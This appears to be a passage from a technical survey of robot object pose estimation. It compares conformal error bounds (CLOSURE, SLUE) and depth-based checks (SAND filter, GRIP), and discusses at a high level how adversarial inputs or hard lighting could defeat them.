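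Later work made the bounds faster to compute. *CLOSURE* (Gao, Tang and colleagues, 2024) estimates the worst error in under 0.3 seconds on average by exploring the pose set from the inside. This search can miss the most extreme poses, so the estimate may be too small.

Shaikewitz, Georgiou and Carlone (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Visual Object Pose Estimation*, kept an outer bound and changed its shape. Earlier methods used spheres, which fit badly because a single colour camera measures distance much less precisely than sideways position. Their method, SLUE, finds an ellipsoid around the estimated pose x̄ that contains the whole pose set:

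(x − x̄)ᵀ H (x − x̄) ≤ 1

where x holds the nine entries of R and the three of t. The matrix H lets the ellipsoid stretch along the camera's line of sight. The fast version takes 39 milliseconds, less than the keypoint network itself, but can be very loose. In one example, its bound on the position of a toy duck reached all the way back to the camera. A tighter version takes 548 milliseconds.

SLUE calibrates each keypoint separately, which makes the guarantee too weak. If each of 10 keypoints has a 90% chance of lying within its region and the errors are independent, the chance that all 10 do is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. On LINEMOD Occlusion, the regions contained 90.7% of the keypoints, but the resulting pose sets contained only 68.5% of the true poses. The ellipsoids that enclose these sets contained 91.1%, but only because they are larger, and Shaikewitz and colleagues call the match with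 90% a coincidence. Yang and Pavone avoid the problem by calibrating on the worst keypoint in each image.

### Why an attack breaks the statistical guarantee

Conformal bounds depend on the new image resembling the calibration images, and an attacker can ensure that it does not. The bounds can also fail without an attack. When Shaikewitz and colleagues calibrated on synthetic images and tested on real ones from YCB-V, regions meant to contain 60% of the keypoints contained 47.4%, though imprecise labels may account for part of the shortfall.

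The coordinated 20-pixel shift that gets past RANSAC would also leave the true keypoints outside circles with a radius of 8 pixels, as long as the heatmap peaks stayed high. The robot would then get a wrong pose with a small error bound. If an attack scattered the keypoints instead, the pose set might be empty, which could serve as an alarm.

An engineer could calibrate on attacked images instead. The bound would then hold for future images attacked in the same way, but not if the attacker changes methods.

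### Testing candidate poses against depth data

Another safeguard is to check the network's answer against a measurement the network did not use. Two early methods did this by comparing renderings of many candidate poses with depth data. *Robust Object Estimation using Generative-Discriminative Inference for Secure Robotics Applications* (Liu, Costantini and colleagues, 2018) tested the first, the SAND filter.

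A typical detector discards every box whose confidence is below a threshold, so later stages cannot recover an object it misses. The SAND filter keeps all the boxes and uses a comparison with depth data to choose among them. With eight of the ten networks tested, it estimated more poses to within 10 cm than a standard detector followed by ICP. For AlexNet, the simplest network, accuracy rose from 66.2% to 78.8%.

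Liu and colleagues also had a robot try to pick up a Coke can in a normal scene, in the dark, with the can partly hidden, and with a brown cover around it. The standard detector found the can only in the normal scene, while the robot with the SAND filter picked it up in all four. The cover changed the can's colours but hardly changed its shape, so the depth comparison still worked. They tested only one scene of each kind, and a lower confidence threshold might have helped the standard detector.

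Chen, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *GRIP*, developed the idea further. GRIP starts with 625 candidate poses, most of them in the boxes with the highest confidence, and gives each a score:

W = 0.1·B + 0.1·F_box + 0.3·F + 0.25·F_edge + 0.25·F_flat

B is the confidence of the box. F is the share of rendered points within 5 mm of the measured surface, and the other terms are similar shares for points inside the box, on sharp edges and on smooth areas. GRIP copies high-scoring candidates, drops low-scoring ones, adds small random movements and repeats. It usually settles after about 150 rounds, which take less than 10 seconds.

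The network's confidence therefore has little effect on the score. A false detection with B = 1 scores 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.4 = 0.46 if only 40% of its points fit, while the right object scores 0.82 if 90% of its points fit, even with B = 0.1. However, an attack that drew nearly all the boxes away from the object could leave too few candidates near the right pose.

The researchers compared GRIP with DOPE, a colour-only keypoint method, and with PoseCNN followed by ICP. They photographed household objects in normal light, in darkness, under a single lamp and in cluttered piles. They scored accuracy over all error limits from 0 to 4 cm, with a score of 1 meaning every estimate was perfect. The table shows averages over the four objects that all three methods could handle, and over all 15 objects for the two methods that covered them.

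| Conditions | DOPE, 4 objects | PoseCNN + ICP, 4 objects | GRIP, 4 objects | PoseCNN + ICP, 15 objects | GRIP, 15 objects |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Normal | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Dark or unusual light | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| Clutter and occlusion | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.36 | 0.50 |

GRIP was the most accurate under all three conditions, but the scoring of the four shared objects favoured it. Chen and colleagues treated all four, including a cracker box and a mustard bottle, as symmetric. An estimate that turned the cracker box back to front could therefore count as correct, although the box's printed sides differ. Depth data cannot reveal that mistake, but a colour-based method might avoid it.

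The GRIP paper uses "adversarial environments" in its full title to mean hard conditions, such as darkness and clutter, and Liu and colleagues mean the same when they describe their scenes as imitations of attacks. Nobody optimised a pattern or a shape against either system, so the results are only indirect evidence about deliberate attacks. The design should help against a pattern that misleads only the colour network. It offers little protection against black cloth or false points, which corrupt the depth data the check relies on.

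GRIP also had trouble with objects that depth cameras record poorly. PoseCNN did better than GRIP on the mug, the scissors and the pitcher in normal light, partly because thin parts such as handles produce few depth points. Two clamps with the same colour and shape but slightly different sizes caused errors in all the methods tested on them. In one cluttered scene, GRIP mistook the extra-large clamp for the large one.

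The same weakness would let a copy of the wrong size pass. If someone replaced a 100 mm cube with a 105 mm one, every visible point of the rendered model could still lie within 5 mm of the measured surface. F would be perfect, and only the edge term might drop. A tighter tolerance would expose the copy, but GRIP would start to reject correct poses too as the tolerance approached the depth camera's noise.
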